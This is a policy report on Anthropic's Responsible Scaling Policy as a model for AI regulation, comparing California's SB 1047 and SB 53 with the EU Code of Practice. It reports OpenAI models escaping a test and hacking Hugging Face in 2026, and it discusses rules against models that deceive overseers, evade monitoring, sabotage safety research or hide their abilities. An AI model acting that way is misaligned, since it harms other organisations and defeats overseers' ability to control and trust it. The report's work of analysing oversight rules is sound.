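# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a template for AI regulation

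## What is a Responsible Scaling Policy, and why did Anthropic call it a prototype for law?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its Claude AI models. It took effect in September 2023, and Anthropic had revised it seven times by May 2026. The policy is built on if-then commitments. If a model shows a particular dangerous ability, Anthropic must have particular safeguards in place before training it further or releasing it. The idea came largely from the researcher Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. Anthropic was the first major developer to adopt it. Within weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told governments that such policies were a prototype for regulation. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require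 something similar of large developers.

### How the 2023 policy worked

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) set out a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level is a set of safeguards, though people also use the label for the models that need them. ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but that knowledge was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of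 billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2. Its staff test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, both after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and every three months. A refusal does not show that the model is unable to help, because someone who stole it could train it to stop refusing for less than 1% of what it cost to train. Anthropic meant the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute, so a model that triggers one should still be slightly below the actual capability threshold.

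If the model triggers the test and ASL-3 security is ready, Anthropic turns on the security and keeps training. If the security isn't ready, training stops while staff work out whether the test was too cautious. If it was, they write a better test and amend the policy before they resume. If the model is close to the threshold, training stays paused until the security exists. If the model has already crossed the threshold, the company locks down the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) and senior executives decide whether to delete them.

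With good security in place, Anthropic may train the model, but it must add a second set of safeguards before anyone, including its own staff, uses it. World-class experts must spend at least dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from the model with all its protections running, and they must fail. Automated filters check for misuse, and the company keeps records of use for at least 30 days. Anthropic can therefore sell a model that contains dangerous knowledge, as long as the experts cannot extract it.

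In the real case, in May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards although it had not determined that the model needed them. By then the policy called for the stricter safeguards whenever the company could not yet place a model far enough below the threshold, and Anthropic decided to act early. It added filters that scan prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic could remove the safeguards if later tests put the model below the threshold.

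### Who checked that Anthropic kept to it

Under version 1.0, Anthropic monitored its own compliance through a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel whose members hold no financial stake in the company. The board could change the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic mentioned external audits only in its sketch of what ASL-4 might involve.

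In a self-review from October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one field had not been designed around the sixfold margin. It judged the danger minimal and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. The lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily. But Anthropic itself had written the rule, failed to meet it, assessed the failure and then loosened the rule, and no outsider could have made it do otherwise because the policy had no legal force.

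### The prototype claim

Amodei made the claim in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. He called Anthropic's policy a first attempt that was almost certainly imperfect. He hoped that companies would improve on one another's versions and that governments would build testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight, taking the best parts of each policy rather than copying Anthropic's text into law.

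A year later, after California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, had failed, Anthropic returned to the theme in an essay, *The case for targeted regulation*. It wrote that responsible scaling policies are "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for it", and urged governments to act within eighteen months. It also conceded that, as described above, the public and lawmakers had no way to verify that any company was following its policy, or to learn what its tests had found. Anthropic proposed three elements for a law.

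The most concrete proposal was transparency. Companies would have to publish a policy that describes, at a high level, their capability thresholds and the safeguards for each. They would also publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models. Anthropic wanted "some mechanism" to check that these statements were true, but did not say what it should be.

If companies only had to publish their policies, one could declare very weak safeguards and follow them faithfully, so Anthropic also asked in the essay for incentives to write good policies. Regulators could name the threats that a policy must address, under some standard of reasonableness, and leave the details to companies. They could set the standards themselves. Or government could compare the policies and hold to account any company that was obviously below the best practice of the others. Anthropic said it was uncertain which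 option would work and asked only that the mechanism be flexible. This choice is the hardest part of the design because it determines whether companies or the state decide what level of safety is enough.

The remaining element was simplicity and focus, meaning that rules should be easy to understand and impose no burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk. Anthropic preferred a federal law, which could override state laws, but saw state laws as a fallback if Congress acted too slowly.

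Anthropic disagreed with the many people in industry who wanted government to regulate particular uses of AI and leave general models alone. Chatbots and many of the business applications built on them are fully general products, so a list of regulated uses would never cover everything a user might do with them. The underlying model is also the easiest thing to track, because training one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

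Anthropic still combines voluntary action with proposals for law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps by the company. In the same month, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models.

### Would company policies speed up regulation or replace it?

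The argument for calling the policy a "prototype" is roughly that a company can try rules on itself and show that a developer can follow them and stay competitive. Rivals then adopt similar rules, and lawmakers require of everyone what most of the industry already does, which is much easier than creating a regime from nothing. Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the policy, described the last step in *RSPs are pauses done right*, saying he thought governments were very good at handling a situation where 80% of the players have committed to safety standards and the other 20% are charging ahead.

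METR, which invented these policies, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, "We expect voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI." It edited that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that METR would seem to be offering company policies as a good substitute for regulation. METR hoped that companies would learn through practice which tests work and what the safeguards cost, and that regulators would later have tested procedures to start from and experienced people to hire. It expected outsiders to want stricter standards than developers had set for themselves.

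Christiano took much the same view. He expected voluntary policies to miss some developers and to lack adequate oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. But he believed the policies made effective regulation more likely, because they showed what was feasible, gave critics something specific to criticize and made costly precautions look legitimate. He said he would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had believed they made effective regulation less likely. He also admitted that he was no expert on policy and was relying partly on the impressions of people who were.

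The sharpest criticism came from Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Established risk management starts by setting an acceptable level of risk, as a probability and a severity, and then requires the operator to show that the real risk is lower. American regulators, for instance, expect a nuclear reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Anthropic's policy contained no such number, so it was unclear how far ASL-3 safeguards were supposed to reduce the danger. Campos also objected to an emergency clause that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that disaster was likely. Campos wanted every responsible scaling policy to open with a notice that such policies "should not be implemented as public policies".

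Other critics worried that a ready-made industry scheme would use up political will that might have gone to a stronger measure. Ministers were looking for something to do about AI in late 2023, and the scheme would let them say they had acted.

Holden Karnofsky supported both a pause in AI development and responsible scaling policies. In 2023 he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and helped METR develop and promote the idea of such policies. He was married to Anthropic's president, which gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. In 2023 he wrote that, if it were up to him, the whole world would pause work on more capable general AI, with regulation to enforce it. He feared that a campaign for a pause would produce a partial one, limited to some countries or to large training runs,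 followed by a rush. He thought an agreement to pause under stated conditions could attract people who considered the danger remote. He said regulation would still be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. If strict rules gained political support, he expected governments to treat company policies as a minimum.

### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

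Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of how the plan had gone with version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Because the company was judging its own idea, the assessment is weak evidence of the plan's successes but better evidence of its failures.

The trial did show that a developer can meet ASL-3 at reasonable cost. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits the policy with making Claude more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). He says the work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared, public goal.

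The thresholds worked much less well. Claude models could now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are out before such trials end. Anthropic calls this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity". A company can deal with it by adding safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But a regulator who wants to keep a product off the market probably needs a finding that will stand up to a challenge, and the trial did not show how to produce one. Anthropic had also counted on clear threshold crossings to persuade other companies and governments to act, but doubtful ones persuaded few people.

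Above ASL-3, the old policy's requirements were hard to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, according to which protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Yet the old policy implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not provide roughly that kind of protection. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

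Some rivals did adopt policies like Anthropic's. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The signatories without one included Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI and Minimax in China, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve out of twenty is 60%, which is below Hubinger's 80%, and the count covers only companies that had made the promise.

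Lawmakers then took up the part that companies already practiced. Anthropic counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice as successes, since all three call on developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Karnofsky is more measured, writing that having a policy of this general kind is a substantial part of the most promising laws, but that no law has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. He explains that it is much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them does yet, which is also why the prototype was supposed to work. The plan achieved little in Washington. Two months before its own eighteen-month deadline, Anthropic wrote that discussion of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level, where competitiveness and growth came first.

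One of the plan's defenders went further, writing in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong that the original theory had depended heavily on turning company policies into regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely. That is too pessimistic about publication requirements, which had already become law in two American states, but it is fair about the conditional pause, which Hubinger and Karnofsky had both hoped governments would one day enforce.

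## How did California come to require published safety frameworks?

California's requirement came from the second of two bills written by state senator Scott Wiener. The first, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest AI models legally responsible for having good safety plans. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The second, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a plan and follow it, but leaves the quality of the plan mostly to them.

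### What SB 1047 would have done

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", much like Anthropic's RSP, and be able to shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control. The protocol would have had to include tests for "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be specific enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed it.

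The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's attorney general, who could have sued for damages or a court order. If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

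A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its protocol was, how closely the developer had followed it, and whether rivals with comparable models had better protocols. A company with a weak protocol would therefore have faced legal risk if its competitors had strong ones.

### What Anthropic asked for and got

Anthropic had asked for something close to that clause. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the July draft, the state could sue a company for large penalties because its protocol fell short of official standards, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what the right standards were. Its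 own leaders had spent months drafting the RSP and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

Anthropic preferred deterrence. Each company would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. If defects in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if somebody else carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that no court would blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the maker cannot prevent it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to try. The weakness of this approach is that companies would be held liable for defective protocols only after a catastrophe.

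Anthropic also wanted the legislature to drop a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division and a requirement that cloud-computing firms check the identity of large customers. It asked for narrower whistleblower protection and for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours.

A month later, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and made liability depend partly on the quality of the protocol. Fortune (2024) reported that they also replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one. But the cloud-computing checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower rules remained. The attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before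 any harm occurred, and Anthropic worried that the yearly audits might bring back some of the enforcement it had objected to.

Anthropic stopped short of endorsing the bill, concluding that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but saying it was not certain. It also told Newsom that more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were established, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

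### The opposition and the veto

In a letter published by NetChoice (2024), eight industry and policy groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that it "regulates model development instead of misuse" and that the harms it addressed were entirely theoretical. They also said the cost threshold was unworkable because large buyers of cloud computing negotiate private prices, which makes the average market price hard to determine.

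Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee (2024), made a more careful case. She supported regulating AI but thought the science was too immature for this bill, which relied on tests and standards that did not exist yet. She also expected developers to stop releasing models openly if they were liable for what strangers did with them, and she doubted that anyone would build a business on a model its developer could switch off. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which partly answered her objection about shutdowns. Her objection about liability was harder to answer, since a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

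Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols.

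### From the working group to SB 53

That same month, Newsom asked three experts to propose a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Its guiding idea was "trust but verify", meaning that developers should publish information about their safety practices and others should be able to check it. The report recommended protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting incidents.

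Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the bill became the vehicle for these ideas. By the time it neared a final vote, lawmakers had removed much of the "verify" half. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" and listed the changes made to satisfy opponents. Lawmakers had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

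Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, praising its use of disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The bill contains most of what the company had asked for in July 2024. Companies write their own frameworks and have 15 days to report most incidents. The bill creates no Frontier Model Division and requires no checks on cloud customers. But it has no liability clause, which Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, but it did not ask again for liability or for any other incentive to write a strong policy.

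### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Newsom had criticized this measure of size in his veto message. Most of the important duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. His objection about small but dangerous models therefore applies to SB 53 at least as much as it did to SB 1047.

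A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it:

- sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests models against them
- chooses safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- protects model weights from theft
- identifies and responds to serious incidents
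- manages the risks of its own internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight
- takes account of national and international standards and of industry best practice
- updates the framework and makes sure that staff carry it out.

SB 53 requires the framework to cover these topics but sets no minimum for any of them. The company must comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is included. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can make changes without anyone's permission, including changes that weaken the framework.

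Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

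The special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest of these companies.

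| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety document | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Developer chooses the standard, then must comply |
| Unreasonably dangerous model | No release | No rule |
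| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

### Did the RSP become law?

In one sense, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did serve as a template for California's law, SB 53. The legislature wrote into the law that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic had made almost exactly this argument for calling its policy a prototype.

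In California, Anthropic is bound by its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP and was published shortly before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, and keep the RSP as a voluntary policy that reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

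The split lets Anthropic promise more in the RSP than it is willing to have a court enforce, since the duty to comply probably does not cover promises that appear only there. The attorney general might argue that the RSP also meets the statute's broad definition of a framework, but that would be a harder case to make. The ban on misleading statements still applies to what Anthropic says about the RSP, so the company could not safely claim to be following a policy it had dropped. Anthropic has said that SB 53 ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", though the company can still abandon them if it does so openly.

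### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the model without the safeguards required for that rating. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these safeguards as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

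OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company had said in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field in completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

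The dispute exposes a gap in SB 53, whoever was right about the wording. The law requires a company to comply with its framework but does not require the framework to be clear, so a company that writes vaguely can defend itself more easily. SB 1047 would have required rules that a third party could readily check. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company need only choose a plan, tell the truth about it and change it before departing from it.

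### The Hugging Face hack

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. SB 53 lists loss of control among the dangers it addresses, but the state found that the hack fell below the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

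The statute's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody will usually meet none of these criteria.

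SB 1047 had a wider definition, which covered any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm because a model acted on its own without a user's request or because technical controls failed. The Hugging Face hack fits that definition much better, although someone would still have had to show that it raised the risk of harm on that scale. Wiener now says Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

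OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the state should amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Other states and California's next step

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

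A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), makes the best case for starting with a law this mild. AI changes so fast that a government may lock in the wrong rules by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence needed for better rules. On this view, the law fails in its main purpose if the state never hears about a serious incident, and the report says California must make sure it gets enough information about such incidents. It also calls for stronger outside evaluation. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 working group and helped write the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic.

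Newsom went further later in 2026, when he issued an executive order convening a new group of experts and directing state agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws, one on independent organizations that verify AI systems and one on a public register of AI auditors. The recommendations came out on November 18. In the announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom criticized Washington for leaving regulation to the companies. Under the recommendations, the state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement,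 in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed in 2024 required outside checks and a shutdown capability. Baseline standards set by the state would go further, because the bill let each company write its own safety protocol and left the courts to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care.

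## What does the EU Code of Practice add to a company's own policy?

The EU's Code of Practice adds detail to steps that companies already had in their own policies and lets a regulator see the results. A company that follows the Code must study four named risks and decide whether they are acceptable before it goes ahead. It must also send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. But the company still chooses how much risk is acceptable.

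### A voluntary code under a compulsory law

The duties themselves come from the EU's AI Act, which covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

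The Code, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance some other way, probably with more paperwork and less certainty.

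The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They worked for nine months, taking comments from AI companies, civil society and other experts.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the Code it agreed to write one for any model with systemic risk and give it to a regulator.

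### One model's path through the chapter

A company that has signed the EU Code of Practice, is training its most capable model yet and plans to sell it in Europe must follow the rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which it must approve at least two weeks before launch. Much of this document resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The framework sets out when the company will run quick tests during training, what levels of danger it recognizes and what safeguards each level calls for. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest danger level its models have reached so far. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year after launch, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate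 and record any failures to follow it.

It then identifies the risks. Every signatory must examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The EU Code of Practice covers manipulation, for which Anthropic's 2023 policy had no threshold. It also requires the company to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, so the company can't assess only the dangers it finds most interesting or easiest to test.

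For each risk, the company works out how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers they have in mind, and must guard against a model that hides what it can do. The chapter suggests that 20 business days or more is enough for most tests.

Next, the company places the model in a "risk tier", which is similar to the RSP's capability threshold. Tiers for the four named risks must be measurable and based on the model's abilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. As Anthropic did in 2023, the company adds a safety margin because its tests may miss something or its safeguards may fail.

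The company must then decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If any is not, the company must not continue developing, selling or using the model until it is. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may need to delay the launch, restrict access or recall a model already on sale. The RSP's if-then commitments worked in a similar way, but Anthropic could rewrite them. A signatory can also rewrite its risk tiers, but it can't drop this step and still claim to follow the Code. SB 53 doesn't require this step.

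The company can choose some safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers or a gradual release, but the chapter sets a minimum for security. The company must aim to protect its model from insiders and from a criminal group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It need not aim to stop the most capable state attackers. The security rules don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

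Before launch, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent a shorter version and the office believes it is acting in good faith. The office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

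Independent evaluators must test the model as well, with two exceptions. The company can skip outside testing if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe point of comparison. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception could become a loophole if companies set their standards for evaluators too high or start looking too late. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about what makes an evaluator qualified and independent.

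After launch, the company must give some outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved.

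### Who gets to read the documents

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication, and the state receives relatively little in private. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives nearly everything, but companies have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards.

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because the framework was available to read. An outside group with only the summary required by the Code would find that harder. But the AI Office could ask for the test results behind a disputed claim, which the Midas Project could not do. The EU's arrangement therefore depends more on officials having the time and skill to use what they receive. The experts who led the drafting thought the office needed many more people. They recommended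 expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff and criticized the Commission's pay and hiring procedures.

### Did the chapter come from Anthropic?

The chapter resembles Anthropic's policy, especially in using capability levels to decide when stronger safeguards are needed. But several companies had similar policies by July 2025, and the chapter doesn't show whether the drafters borrowed from one in particular.

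Other parts clearly come from the AI Act, which requires companies to assess risks, evaluate models, secure them and report incidents. The concern with fundamental rights, which Anthropic's policy did not cover, also comes from the Act. The chapter cites recital 110 of the Act as a basis for its list of four risks, and that recital already mentions weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Standard risk management, as set out in ISO 31000, involves identifying a risk, analyzing it, deciding whether it is acceptable and then treating it. It is also standard for a company to divide responsibility between the managers who run a risky activity, the people who monitor it and those who check that the system works. The Code requires a decision about acceptable risk, and in that respect it is closer to what Campos wanted in 2023 than to the RSP.

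### Too heavy, or too soft?

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also allowed smaller companies to submit less detailed reports and let signatories reuse earlier assessments that still apply. But they conceded that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better measure. If the Commission does neither, the complaint about burden will become much stronger.

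The opposite criticism is that companies still judge their own risks. The chapter requires them to estimate probability and severity, but allows "moderate" as an answer. It sets no numerical limit like the one Campos cited for nuclear reactors. The glossary even defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best.

In the statement they issued with the chapter, the chairs mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but did not answer this criticism directly. The best reply is in the chapter itself, which requires companies to justify their criteria and to have "state of the art" frameworks and tests. The glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a company with a weak framework could fall short even if it followed that framework perfectly. These requirements resemble an option Anthropic raised in 2024, that government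 should hold companies to the best of one another's policies. They give the AI Office grounds to challenge a company's judgment, but how strict the standard is in practice will depend on whether the office uses those grounds.

### Enforcement since August 2026

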